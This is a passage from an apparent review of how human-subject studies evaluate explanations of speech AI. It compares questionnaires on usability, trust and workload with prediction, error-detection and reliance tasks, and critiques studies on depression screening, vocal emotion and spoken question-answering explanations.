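SUS scores are not percentages. To help interpret them, Bangor, Kortum and Miller (2009), in *Determining What Individual SUS Scores Mean*, also asked users in nearly 1,000 SUS surveys to pick an adjective for the product. MeasuringU, a usability consultancy, reports that "OK" corresponded to a score of 51, "good" to 71 and "excellent" to scores above 85. The neurologist's score of 67.5 is slightly below "good", and the 82 that five clinicians gave Haghbin and colleagues' interface is between "good" and "excellent".

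An average from five people is very uncertain. If their scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval would extend about 15 points either side of the average, so an average of 82 would have an interval from 67 to 97. *Empirical Decision Rules for Improving the Uncertainty Reporting* warns that intervals from small samples can be too wide to match to an adjective and can extend past the ends of the scale.

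Brooke's first analysis of the SUS used 20 people, and the HRI Scale Database's *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025), an entry in a university catalogue of questionnaires, records that his paper reported no test of reliability or validity. Researchers have since used the scale widely. A bigger problem for studies of explanations is that the score describes the whole product. In a speech tool, that includes the audio player and the transcript layout, so the tool could score well even if nobody read its explanations.

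### Trust and workload scales

One established trust questionnaire, published by Jian, Bisantz and Drury in 2000, has twelve statements about an automated system. Five are negative, for example that the system is deceptive or that the user is wary of it, and seven are positive, for example that it is dependable. Respondents rate each statement from 1 to 7. Researchers subtract the ratings of negative statements from 8, so a wariness rating of 2 counts as 6, and then average all twelve.

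Many researchers write their own questions instead. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues list examples from health care, including "Do you trust the AI assistance?" and "The application enhances my trust in AI predictions". To answer the second, people must judge what caused their trust as well as how much they have, and they may not know the cause. Answers to such different questions are hard to compare. Some studies save time by using only one question, but *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* points out that a single question is usually less reliable than several.

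*The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, measured workload with questions such as "How mentally demanding was the task?", which clinicians answered on a five-point scale. Another question, "How stressed, and annoyed were you?", has no clear answer for a clinician who was stressed but not annoyed.

A low workload score can mean that the explanation made the case easier to understand, or that the user stopped thinking about the case and accepted the output. Researchers can tell these apart only by looking at the user's decisions.

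### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is what a person does with a system's output. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, take this distinction from Lee and See (2004), who define trust as expecting an agent to help you achieve your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you have something to lose. Questionnaires suit trust because nobody can observe an attitude directly. Researchers can observe reliance by recording whether people follow the system's advice.

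Researchers often use the word "trust" for both trust and reliance, so results can seem to conflict when studies measured different things. Scharowski and colleagues give the example of an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Lai and Tan defined trust as the share of cases in which people followed the model, which is a measure of reliance, and found that heat maps increased it. Cheng and others showed people an algorithm for university admissions, measured trust itself with a survey scale, and found that the way they explained the algorithm made no difference.

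People can rely on a system they do not trust. A dispatcher may doubt a cardiac arrest alert but follow it because missing a real arrest is so dangerous. A neurologist may trust a screening score and still overrule it because she is confident in her own view after examining the patient. Scharowski and colleagues write that, besides trust, reliance is affected by factors such as workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task. They also cite an experiment by Dzindolet and others in which people rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

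Researchers may be wrong if they predict people's behaviour from questionnaire answers alone, or infer their feelings from behaviour alone. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) recommends measuring both. For instance, an explanation could make people follow a system more often even though they felt they could not trust it, which would be a poor result.

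### A pilot study of depression screening

In *A Pilot Study on Clinician-AI Collaboration in Diagnosing Depression from Speech*, Feng and Chaspari (2024) gave usability, workload and trust questions to ten people who had used a speech system with explanations. Feng and Chaspari knew of no earlier user study of health professionals working with a speech model for diagnosis. All ten participants were women studying clinical psychology or a related field, nine of them at doctoral level.

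Each participant reviewed four recorded interviews from DAIC-WOZ, a research collection in which a person behind the scenes controls an on-screen interviewer. Feng and Chaspari randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of the interface, so nobody could compare versions:

- Three people had the audio and subtitles, without any AI.
- Three people also had the model's estimate of the probability of depression. This is an output-only condition, which shows the system's output without an explanation so that researchers can isolate the effect of the explanation.
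- Four people had all of this plus explanations. A plot showed how much each utterance contributed to the estimate, and a spectrogram had white marks on the regions that the system identified as informative.

After each recording, participants judged whether the speaker had depression and explained their decision. They also rated how confident they were in it and how mentally demanding the task was. If there was an AI, they rated their agreement with the statement "I trusted the system" as well. After all four recordings, they completed the System Usability Scale (SUS) and, if they had used the AI, a trust scale with six statements, such as "I can depend on the system".

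| Measure | Audio and subtitles | Plus probability | Plus explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Higher | Higher | Lowest |
| Confidence in own decision | Similar to the group with explanations | Lowest | Similar to the group without AI |
| Ease of use, on most questions | Best | Middle | Worst |
| Trust after each recording | Not applicable | Higher | Lower |
| Six-statement trust scale at the end | Not applicable | Lower | Higher |

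The two trust measures gave opposite results. Feng and Chaspari suggest that people need time to build trust in an unfamiliar and complex interface. If so, trust among participants who received explanations should have risen from the first recording to the last, but they report only averages over the four recordings. The difference may also come from the wording, since one measure is a single statement and the other combines six, or from chance. They nevertheless conclude in the abstract that more explanation "enhances user trust", which only the scale at the end supports. In the paper's summary, they also describe trust in the group with explanations as comparable to trust in the group without AI, although the latter did not complete the trust scale.

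The groups were so small that if one of the three people in the output-only group had answered a question one point higher, that group's average would have risen by a third of a point. The groups also differed in training. All three people in the output-only group were studying clinical psychology, but only one of the four in the group with explanations was. The others were studying cognitive neuroscience, public health and educational psychology. People with less training in diagnosis might well respond differently to an AI, whether or not it explains its output. Feng and Chaspari also changed the procedure after the first six participants, moving questions that checked people's understanding of the interface to just after the tutorial.

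The comments about spectrograms are more informative than the averages. A tutorial video explained what a spectrogram is and which patterns might indicate depression, such as very dark or very light areas and uneven energy across frequencies. Participants still rated the spectrogram as hard to understand, though they rated the other AI displays mostly favourably. One said that the definition was clear but that she would need more practice before she could learn anything from the spectrogram. Another disliked looking at it because it required so much knowledge. A third, who was shown only the probability, found that the tutorial introduced too many new ideas at once.

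The white marks had another problem that the participants could hardly have noticed. The model has an encoder, which learns to tell vowels apart, and a second part, which uses the encoder's results to judge depression. Feng and Chaspari expected users to look for evidence of depression in the marked regions, but they describe the marks as showing what most influenced the encoder. A marked region may therefore show how the model recognised an "ah" rather than why it gave a high probability of depression.

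Feng and Chaspari ran no significance tests because the sample was too small. They also do not report how accurate each group's diagnoses were, even though they collected a judgement from every participant on every recording, 40 in all. Readers therefore can't tell whether the greater confidence in the group with explanations came with better decisions.

Accuracy figures would still not have shown over-reliance, which means following a wrong output, because the model was right about all four speakers. The speakers had scored 3, 7, 12 and 16 on the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire with a usual cut-off of 10, and the model's output agreed with the questionnaire every time. A participant who copied the AI without listening would have got every case right by that standard. Participants could have under-relied on the model by overriding a correct output, but the results do not cover this.

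The choice of recordings also made the model look better than it is, because participants saw only its successes before rating their trust in it. On the set from which the recordings came, its macro-F1 score, which averages performance on speakers with and without depression, was 0.65 out of 1. Several participants said they would check its output against the standard diagnostic criteria or use it only as a supplement, but an interview cannot show whether they would rely on it this way in a busy clinic.

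### The same recogniser with a virtual agent

People's trust in a system can rise even when the system doesn't change. In *Do you trust me?*, Weitz, Schiller and colleagues (2019) had 30 people speak ten English words into a simple speech recogniser. Two of the words, "core" and "eleven", were missing from its training vocabulary, so it was certain to get them wrong. After each word, the screen showed the recogniser's answer and a spectrogram with evidence for that answer in green and evidence against it in red. Labels divided the spectrogram into phonemes, the individual sounds of the word.

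Half of the participants also saw Gloria, an animated woman who commented on the results. She might say that the system was fairly sure of a word, or point out which phoneme had helped it most. Her comments repeated information already on the screen. Both groups then completed the twelve-statement trust questionnaire.

Participants with Gloria gave the system an average trust score of 5.42 out of 7, compared with 4.48 for those without her, a large and statistically significant difference. The paper prints 5.12 for the Gloria group, but this appears to be an error, because its scores for the twelve statements average 5.42 and only that figure fits the reported significance test. The biggest gap was in wariness, which averaged 1.53 with Gloria and 3.80 without her. Participants with Gloria also found the system significantly less deceptive and agreed more that they trusted it. They rated it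 somewhat more dependable and reliable, but those differences were not significant after correction for multiple tests.

In a longer paper, Weitz, Schiller and colleagues (2020), in *Let me explain!*, compared four groups of 15:

| What participants received besides the visual explanation | Mean trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.48 |
| Gloria's comments as text | 4.89 |
| Gloria's comments as speech | 5.12 |
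| Gloria's speech and animated figure | 5.42 |

Trust rose steadily as the agent became more like a person, and the trend was significant. However, the groups with the least and most human-like agents match the 2019 groups in average age, numbers of men and women, and spread of trust scores. They appear to be the same 30 people. If so, the paper adds two new groups but does not replicate the original comparison.

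The recogniser was the same for every group. If people without Gloria trusted it less than it deserved, she may have corrected their view. If they already trusted it about as much as it deserved, she produced over-trust, meaning more confidence than the system's accuracy warrants. The questionnaire cannot distinguish these cases, because no score on it marks the right level of trust for a recogniser that gets at least two words in ten wrong. Participants also did not have to accept or reject an answer, so there were no decisions to examine. They already knew which word they had said, whereas a doctor reading a dementia score does not know the correct answer beforehand.

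Gloria may also have increased trust partly by helping people understand the explanation, since she directed their attention to particular phonemes, but the studies provide little evidence of this. The four groups did not differ significantly in how sufficient they found the visual explanations, and their average ratings were only around 4 out of 7. Weitz and colleagues did not test whether participants could predict the recogniser's errors.

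These results make trust scores hard to interpret in other speech studies. When a written rationale raises trust, people may have found its reasons convincing, or they may have responded only to its fluent and friendly presentation. A good explanation should sometimes lower trust, especially when it shows that the output is wrong.

### Trust scores alongside decisions

Speech studies that combine a trust scale with decisions about right and wrong outputs are hard to find. The closest later example is *PITCH* (2024), a study of fake voices on phone calls. Its system sets the caller a task and checks the response for signs of a computer-generated voice. In one experiment, 100 people listened to recordings, judged whether each was real or fake and rated their confidence in that judgement. They also received the system's classification and a reason for it, such as a distorted voice or a failure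 to do the task.

In *PITCH*, the machine's help increased people's accuracy on every type of task. Their confidence rose when the machine agreed with them, even if both were wrong, and fell when it disagreed. Confidence in one's own judgement is different from trust in the system, but *PITCH* could relate it to errors because it recorded people's decisions on real and fake voices.

Speech researchers could borrow the design of *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), which used written questions. Each participant worked through eight problems with an AI system that answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged the AI's answers, earned 25 cents for each correct judgement and rated their trust in the system on a seven-point scale. Researchers can then check whether people who report more trust also accept more wrong answers.

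In the depression study, participants who used the AI already gave a trust rating and a diagnosis after each recording. The study mainly lacked planted errors, wrong outputs that researchers include on purpose to see whether people catch them. Planting errors in half of the outputs may be too much, because it could make people unusually suspicious. A questionnaire item such as "I would rely on the AI system's recommendations", which the 2026 study also included, measures what participants intend to do and cannot replace a record of what they decide.

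### The case for questionnaires

Questionnaires are still worth using, especially early in development. An explanation that people cannot read is unlikely to improve their decisions, and testing with a handful of users is enough to reveal the problem. Feng and Chaspari learned that their spectrogram was too difficult from ten students with four recordings each. They now plan to design better tutorials with clinicians, try other ways of picturing speech and let users hide the spectrogram. A trial large enough to measure diagnostic accuracy would have cost far more, and if the explanations had made no difference, the researchers might not have known why.

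Open questions are useful because they can reveal what is missing from a display, which a trust score does not show. Participants in *Let me explain!* wanted to see what the correct word would have looked like when the recogniser got one wrong, and some wanted to ask the agent questions.

Attitudes also affect whether people use a tool. A physician who finds a speech screener tiring or does not trust it may never open it, however accurate it is. A low score is more informative here than a high one because it gives developers a reason to fix the display before they ask neurologists to spend time on a larger study. A high score does not show whether the explanation helps anyone notice a wrong output.

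## Listening and prediction tasks

In a performance test, people do a task with a correct answer, such as guessing which emotion a model will assign to a voice, and researchers count how often they get it right. Ratings and questionnaires instead record what people think of an explanation.

### Three tasks and their scores

| Task | What the participant receives | What the participant does | What a high score shows |
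|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The recording and the explanation, without the output | Guesses the model's output | People can anticipate the model, provided that people without the explanation score lower |
| Naming the class | Only the explanation, such as an audio extract | Names what the model detected | The explanation contains recognisable signs of that class |
| Error detection | The output, the explanation and usually the recording | Accepts or rejects the output | People can tell right outputs from wrong ones |

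In a prediction task, also called simulation, the correct answer is whatever the model produced, even if the model was wrong. Suppose a model correctly labels 80 of 100 clips of emotional speech. A listener who recognises every emotion and ignores the explanations will match the model on those 80 clips. Only the other 20 can show whether she understands how the model behaves, because there she has to predict its mistakes. The explanation must also not give away the label, as a rationale that mentions "the speaker's angry tone" would.

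People can name a class without knowing anything about the model. If a system played the same stock recording of a bark whenever it detected a dog, every listener would name the class correctly, even though the bark had nothing to do with the recording the system had analysed.

Error detection is the closest of these tasks to what a dispatcher or a neurologist does. A participant who accepts every output will score as well as the system, so researchers need a comparison condition that shows the output without an explanation, and enough wrong outputs to test whether participants catch them. Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether participants relied on the system too much or too little, so researchers need to measure how often they accept wrong outputs and how often they reject correct ones.

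### Three explanations of vocal emotion

*Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process* contains the most detailed performance test for a speech model. Zhang and Lim trained a neural network on RAVDESS, a set of 7,356 clips in which 24 actors read fixed sentences in eight ways: neutral, calm, happy, fearful, surprised, sad, disgusted and angry. The finished system identified the right emotion in 78.5 per cent of test clips, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. It also produced saliency maps, counterfactual voices and named cues, all of which compared the predicted emotion with another.

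The saliency map starts with Grad-CAM, a standard method that scores each point on a spectrogram for its contribution to a given emotion. Some points matter for every emotion and so do not explain why the model chose one over another. To play these down, Zhang and Lim multiplied each point's score for the predicted emotion by one minus its score for the comparison emotion. A point that scores 0.8 for happy and 0.9 for angry is left with

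0.8 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.08,

while a point that scores 0.6 for happy and 0.1 for angry keeps 0.54. The system then adds up the scores over all frequencies and displays them as a purple bar under the transcript, with darker purple for more important moments. Users therefore never had to read a spectrogram.

Zhang and Lim made the counterfactual voices with StarGAN-VC, a voice conversion model meant to change the emotion of a clip but keep the words and the speaker. During training, one network alters the clip, a second checks whether the result sounds real, and a third checks whether it has the intended emotion. The first network must also be able to turn the altered clip back into the original, which discourages other changes.

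A classifier recognised the intended emotion in only 30.7 per cent of the converted voices and the right actor in 60.2 per cent. Because this was not good enough, Zhang and Lim instead gave participants real recordings of the same actor saying the same sentence with a different emotion. This solved the quality problem, but unlike a true counterfactual, a real recording shows only how the actor performs another emotion. Someone could have picked it from the dataset without using the model.

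The named cues are six properties of the voice that most people can understand. The system measures them in the original clip and the comparison clip, weights each difference by how much it influenced the choice of emotion, and converts the results into "lower", "similar" or "higher". Zhang and Lim trained this last step on averages across the dataset. For each pair of emotions, they tested whether the actors' voices differed significantly on each cue. The system's answers matched these patterns 71.9 per cent of the time.

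A cue can therefore match the general pattern but be wrong about the two clips the user hears. Happy and surprised voices might have similar speaking rates on average, even if one actor speaks much faster when surprised. One participant disagreed with the system about this cue for these two emotions. Zhang and Lim suggest that people and the system may differ in how finely they detect such differences, but the participant may have been right about the clips.

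### One clip, step by step

Suppose an actor says "Kids are talking by the door" in a happy voice. A participant who has all three explanations plays the clip but does not see the model's output. She thinks the speaker sounds happy or perhaps surprised.

She selects "neutral" as the comparison and hears the same actor say the sentence in a neutral voice. The screen lists how the original differs from the neutral version. She then does the same for "angry". The comparisons in the table are the general patterns Zhang and Lim found for happy voices.

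| Cue | How the system measures it | Happy compared with neutral | Happy compared with angry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrillness | Share of the sound's energy above 500 Hz | Higher | Lower |
| Loudness | Average amplitude | Higher | Lower |
| Average pitch | Average fundamental frequency | Higher | Similar |
| Pitch range | How much the fundamental frequency varies | Higher | Similar |
| Speaking rate | Words per second | Similar | Higher |
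| Pauses | Share of the clip spent in pauses | Similar | Higher for angry, so lower for happy |

The purple bar might be darkest under "talking", which tells her where to listen again but not what to listen for.

Finally, she divides 100 points among the emotions according to how likely she thinks each one is. Her score is the number of points she gives to the correct emotion. If the correct emotion is happy and she gives 60 to happy, 30 to surprised and 10 to angry, she scores 60. If she gives 45 to happy and 55 to surprised, she still scores 45, even though her first choice is wrong. This method measures partial knowledge that a count of right and wrong answers would miss.

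### The think-aloud study

Zhang and Lim first studied how people used the explanations. They recruited 14 people, 11 women and three men, from a university mailing list and listened over Zoom as each worked through three clips. Participants labelled the emotion in each clip on their own, then saw the system's prediction, which was always correct, and could change their answer. The prediction usually came with some form of explanation.

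Without help, people listened for many of the things the explanations describe. One inferred sadness from a flat voice, and another used shrillness to tell fear from surprise. Several also listened to how the pitch moved at the end of the sentence, where a rise suggested surprise and a fall suggested sadness. The system had no cue for the direction of pitch movement. Its pitch range measures only how much the pitch varies.

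Some of the purple marks covered the gaps between words, and participants wanted the colour on the text itself. One replayed the highlighted words to judge their intonation and decided the marks were in the wrong place. Many participants found the comparison voices intuitive, but some had trouble with the cues, which one called too abstract to use. Comparing voices could still support a wrong answer. One woman checked her intuition about a sad clip by comparing it with the actor's neutral, sad and happy voices, and wrongly answered that it was neutral.

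### The controlled study

The larger study used a prediction task. Zhang and Lim had planned to show people the model's output and have them verify it, but in a pilot, participants tended to copy the output without studying the explanation. The researchers therefore hid the output, which made copying impossible but made the task less like real use.

The researchers recruited 175 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and excluded 14 who never played a clip. The remaining 161 had passed a test of their audio equipment, hearing and understanding of the display. The researchers randomly assigned them to five conditions, with about 32 people in each. Participants practised on eight clips, learning the correct answer after each, then labelled 16 more without feedback. They earned three dollars plus a bonus of up to one dollar for quick, correct answers.

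The table compares each explanation with no explanation. Zhang and Lim ran many comparisons, so they counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.005.

| Explanation | Points given to the correct emotion | Rated helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency bar | No improvement | Marginally higher (p = 0.0443) |
| Comparison voices | Marginally higher (p = 0.0160) | Higher |
| Comparison voices and named cues | Significantly higher (p = 0.0007) | Higher |
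| All three | No improvement | Higher |

Participants who received all three explanations together found them helpful but labelled emotions no better than those who received none, which shows the value of measuring performance. One said he was unsure how to apply all the information, and no one described using several parts together. Participants were equally confident in every condition, so their confidence did not indicate which explanations had worked. Those with all three explanations took about five seconds longer per clip than those with none, but the difference was not significant, so time was not the obstacle.

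The size of the benefit is hard to judge because Zhang and Lim give the average scores only in a chart. A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference, but the difference may still be small. The F statistic was much lower for the type of explanation (4.2) than for the participant's unaided skill (64.4), the emotion (81.8) or the particular clip (80.2). F statistics don't measure the size of an effect either, but these suggest that scores depended mostly on participants' unaided skill and the clips they heard.

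The evidence that cues add something to the voices is also indirect. Voices with cues passed the threshold and voices alone did not, but Zhang and Lim do not report a direct comparison between the two. Two conditions that hardly differ can fall on opposite sides of a threshold. Their conclusion that adding the saliency bar cancels the benefit of the other explanations has the same problem. Both conclusions may be correct, but a new study would need to test them directly.

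A more basic problem is that the model was right about every clip. Zhang and Lim chose only correct predictions because they wanted to study the forms of explanation, not the effects of errors. The model's output therefore always matched the actor's intended emotion, so a participant could score 100 without knowing anything about the model. The comparison voices made this especially easy. One participant narrowed the options to a few emotions, listened to the actor perform each of them, and gave the most points to the closest match. This is a sensible way to identify an emotion, but it would work equally well without a model.

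The study is therefore good evidence that hearing the same person in other moods, with a list of differences, helps people recognise acted emotion. It is much weaker evidence that participants understood the model, and no evidence that they could have caught its mistakes. On clips the model got wrong, good comparison voices might even lower participants' scores, because participants would choose the true emotion instead of the one the model chose.

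The results also do not rule out saliency in general. With about 32 people per condition, the study could have missed a modest benefit, and it tested only one form of saliency, a bar aligned with words. Zhang and Lim note that their results contradict a 2021 study by Wang and Yin, in which feature importance scores helped people more than counterfactuals did. People may have struggled to use the purple bar because it shows importance without naming a feature, whereas Wang and Yin used tables of data in which every feature has a name.

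### Explanations made of sound

An explanation can also be part of the recording. *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* trains a second network to choose which parts of the spectrogram to keep. This network is trained to choose parts that keep the classifier confident in its original answer when used alone, and that reduce its confidence when removed. The method then turns the kept parts back into sound, using phase information from the original recording because the spectrogram lacks it.

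The paper reports a machine version of the class-naming task, in which the classifier receives only the extract and the test is whether its answer stays the same. The answer stayed the same for 42 per cent of the new method's extracts, compared with 33 per cent for Grad-CAM and 15 per cent or less for the other existing methods. Most of the new method's extracts therefore still left out something the classifier needed. The method also has a setting that makes extracts sound more natural, but this made them slightly less faithful. At the strongest level tested, the share of unchanged answers fell to 37 per cent.

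People's preferences in the user study measure only plausibility. A stronger test would be to play each extract without a label, ask people to name the sound, and compare their answers with the classifier's. The study also used recordings of environmental sounds, not speech, and a bark is easier to separate from its background than hoarseness is from a voice.

Becker and colleagues compared audible with visual explanations using AudioMNIST, their collection of spoken digits. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through a network and divides its output among the points of the spectrogram or waveform. They concluded from a user study that people could interpret the audible explanations better. This is unsurprising for digits, since anyone who speaks the language can recognise a fragment of "seven". The result may not extend to half a second of slightly breathy voice,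 which an untrained listener might hear clearly without knowing what it means.

Word-level explanations should be easier to test with people, but the 2023 version of *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features* did not include such a test. In the abstract, Pastor and colleagues describe their explanations as plausible to humans, but they acknowledge under limitations that they judged this themselves and still planned a user study. They tested the explanations more thoroughly without people, by silencing the audio of each word in turn and recording how far the model's probability for its answer fell. Silencing the highest-scoring words lowered the probability about twice as much as silencing words at random.

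An example from Pastor and colleagues shows why they need outside participants. For the command "Turn up the bedroom heat", the model correctly predicted that the speaker wanted an increase. The word "up" understandably had the highest score, 0.545, but "the" scored 0.260, slightly more than "turn" at 0.250. Pastor and colleagues consider the explanation plausible and write that one can trust the model for this prediction. Other people might agree, overlook the score for "the", or take it as a sign that something is wrong. To find out, researchers could hide the model's answer and ask people to predict it from the scores, including for commands that the model misunderstood.

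Highlighted words also seem to account for less of the model's answer for emotion than for commands. When Pastor and colleagues kept only the highlighted words, the probability of the model's answer fell by 0.06 to 0.16 for commands but by 0.31 for emotion. This is plausible because a speaker's mood can affect the whole sentence. In an emotion study, participants who saw only the highlighted words might do poorly because the explanation was incomplete, even if they used it well.

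### Explanations read aloud

A voice assistant often has no screen, so it must speak its explanation as well as its answer. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) tested whether hearing explanations rather than seeing them affects how well people detect errors. Their system used text from Wikipedia to answer factual questions that people had typed into Google, and a speech synthesiser read the results aloud. The study is therefore about spoken explanations, not explanations of a speech model.

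The team hired 525 Mechanical Turk workers, 75 for each of seven conditions. Each worker judged 40 answers, half of them wrong. Workers earned 15 cents for accepting a correct answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one, while rejecting an answer didn't change their pay. These payments gave workers a reason to be careful, and the even split meant someone who accepted everything would be right only half the time.

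The simplest condition had only the answer. The next added the system's confidence, which the team had adjusted to match how often the system was right. The other conditions had both and added evidence, which was either the Wikipedia sentence that contained the answer, a whole paragraph, or a one-sentence summary that the researchers wrote by hand. The team removed each worker's first four answers before calculating accuracy.

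| What people received | Correct decisions | Median time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Heard the answer only | 57.2% | 10.2 seconds |
| Heard the answer and confidence | 68.1% | 9.4 seconds |
| Heard these and a paragraph | 70.4% | 44.9 seconds |
| Heard these and a written summary | 71.3% | 24.4 seconds |
| Heard these and one sentence | 75.6% | 24.3 seconds |
| Read these and one sentence | 74.7% | 10.4 seconds |
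| Read these and a paragraph | 77.6% | 16.1 seconds |

The confidence figure alone added almost 11 percentage points, so it is a demanding baseline for any explanation. The spoken sentence added another 7.5 points, a significant improvement, but the spoken paragraph and summary did not do significantly better than the confidence figure alone. If the spoken paragraph had been compared only with the bare answer, it would have appeared to add 13 points, even though the confidence figure alone provided most of that gain.

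People who heard the sentence accepted 34 per cent of the wrong answers, while those who heard only the confidence accepted 40 per cent. Half of the answers were wrong, so the overall accuracy implies that people accepted about 85 per cent of the right answers with the sentence and about 76 per cent without it. More of the benefit therefore came from accepting right answers than from rejecting wrong ones.

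People made correct decisions 77.6 per cent of the time when they read a paragraph on a screen, against 70.4 per cent when they heard the same paragraph aloud. Readers can skip ahead, go back and compare the question with the evidence, while listeners have to follow at the speaker's pace and hold the question in memory. The spoken paragraphs lasted 30 to 40 seconds. Nearly 65 per cent of listeners thought the responses were too long, while over 85 per cent of readers thought the length was right.

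*Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) reports that the summary was significantly worse than the sentence, even though both took equally long to hear, so length was not the only problem. The summary contained more information, and more people called it long. This condition deserves attention now that language models can write such summaries, which may be hard to follow by ear even if they look efficient on a page.

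The 2021 paper describes the same experiment but changes one prediction. According to the 2020 paper, the team predicted that the summary would do better than confidence alone, but according to the 2021 paper, they predicted that it would do better than the single sentence. Both papers describe their predictions as preregistered, meaning the team recorded them before collecting the data, so one paper must be mistaken. The results supported neither prediction.

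The evidence that longer explanations are better on a screen is also weaker than both papers suggest. The difference between the paragraph and the sentence was 2.9 points, and both papers give its p-value as below 0.4. Unless that is a misprint for 0.04, the difference could easily be due to chance. No participant read an answer with only a confidence figure, so the gain from adding evidence on a screen is unknown.

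The choice of questions probably made the explanations look more useful. The team removed questions that the system had answered correctly while citing irrelevant evidence. In the remaining questions, the evidence for a right answer always supported it, so weak evidence reliably indicated a wrong answer. In ordinary use, weak evidence would not be a reliable sign, and people would sometimes reject right answers because of it. However, the team also removed easy errors, such as answering a question about a date with a place.

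Participants' ratings reflected these differences poorly. In every condition that included a confidence figure, with or without an explanation, at least 80 per cent of participants found the responses helpful. Half of those who heard only the answer still found it helpful.

People tended to make mistakes on the same questions. In 60 to 65 per cent of the errors, the evidence was plausible but did not answer the question. For example, the system named Saint Anthony of Padua as the patron saint of adoptive parents and quoted a sentence about his birth and religious order. Another 30 to 35 per cent of the errors involved words shared by the question and the evidence. When asked how many teams play in baseball's National League, the system answered 30. Its evidence began with "A total of 30 teams play in the National League (NL) and American League" and then gave the number in each league as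 15. Listeners, unlike readers, would have had to replay the audio to check that sentence again.

Spoken explanations pose an additional problem for speech AI because the evidence is itself a sound. A neurologist cannot listen to a patient's pauses and to a description of them at the same time, and a spoken rationale would compete with the caller's voice for a dispatcher's attention. For a recording, the system could play a short extract and then name what to listen for. On a live call, a few words on a screen would probably be less disruptive. González and colleagues did not test either situation.

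### From actors to patients and callers

Zhang and Lim suggest that later studies test their explanations in coaching call-centre staff and in mental-health monitoring. Their existing results indicate what might work in those settings, but not how well it would work.

Recordings of acted emotion have a correct label because the actor was told which emotion to express. A real caller has no such instructions and may be angry but polite, or frightened and irritated at once. Participants also had to judge emotion from the sound of the voice alone, since the sentences had no emotional content. Call-centre agents know what the caller has said and why she is calling, which may help them more than comparing pitch.

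The most useful explanation, a recording of the same speaker saying the same words with a different emotion, would also be difficult to provide. RAVDESS contains such recordings, with each actor saying the same words in eight emotions. A call centre has no recording of a new caller making the same complaint calmly, so it would have to synthesise one. Zhang and Lim decided that their synthetic voices were too poor to use. Better voice conversion may solve this problem, but participants would then be comparing a real voice with an artificial one, which might differ in ways unrelated to emotion. For dementia, a clinic might use a recording of the same patient from several years earlier, which would show how her speech has changed but not which changes affected the model.

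Clinicians' training could make explanations more or less useful to them. Zhang and Lim point out that nearly everyone can already recognise emotion in a voice, which leaves less for an explanation to add. Without help, their participants chose the correct emotion from eight options about half of the time. Explanations might therefore be more valuable for specialised judgements, such as the severity of a speech disorder. But a speech-language pathologist already knows how to listen for irregular pauses, so she might learn nothing from a list of cues that would be new to a lay person.

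In the test of which cues people could hear, participants were best at judging differences in speaking rate and shrillness, and worst at judging the proportion of pauses and the variation in pitch. Pauses are among the most readily cited features in explanations of dementia screening. If listeners cannot judge them reliably, replaying the recording is a weak check on such an explanation. However, the participants were lay people, and they heard actors read single sentences lasting about three seconds. Pauses in a patient's two-minute description of a picture may be much easier to notice, and pathologists have practised listening for them.

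A small study could test whether explanations help speech pathologists as much as they help lay people. Both groups would judge the same patient recordings, some with wrong severity grades. Half of each group would see only the grade, and the other half would see the grade with named cues. If the cues helped lay people reject wrong grades but made no difference to pathologists, results from Mechanical Turk would be a poor basis for designing clinical tools.

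## Measuring whether people rely on the right outputs

A reliance experiment measures how often people follow a system's right outputs and override its wrong ones. In the usual design, each participant judges the same case twice, first unaided and then with the system's output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 such experiments, and 20 of them used that sequence. Twenty of the 22 also recruited novices, so most of what researchers know about the method comes from people without relevant expertise.

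### The core experiment

In a test of a dementia screener, a primary care physician might play a two-minute recording of someone describing a picture and decide whether to refer the speaker for further tests. She then sees the screener's output, either alone or with an explanation, and decides again. She does this for several dozen recordings without learning which of her answers were right. The researchers assign physicians to the two conditions at random, so that the explanation is the only systematic difference between the groups.

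The unaided judgement shows what the physician would have done without the system. If she and the screener both favour a referral, her final answer matches the output even if she ignored it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, point out that simpler measures, such as the share of correct outputs that people follow, do not separate these coincidences from genuine reliance. There is also an ethical difference between a physician who gave up a right answer because of a wrong output and one who would have made the same mistake alone.

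Without an output-only condition, researchers would credit the explanation with changes that the output alone had caused. They also need planted errors, which several of the speech studies lacked. Real mistakes are better than invented ones because they come with the explanations the system actually produced, and researchers can usually find enough of them in a model's test results. The recording must also contain some sign of the mistake. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random ones, which have no pattern. If all errors were random, it would be best to follow either the person or the system, whichever was more accurate on average. Researchers should know the error rate so that they can recalculate the results for a clinic where the system errs more or less often.

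Some studies add a control condition with an uninformative explanation. Lai and Tan, for example, highlighted randomly chosen words in their experiment on fake hotel reviews. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed the data and estimated that a real heat map raised accuracy by 10 percentage points and a random one by 7. The uncertainty intervals overlap, so the real map may have been no better than the random one. Perhaps any highlighting made the system look more competent, and people did better because they followed a fairly accurate system more often. For speech, the equivalent control could be a saliency map taken from a different recording of the same length.

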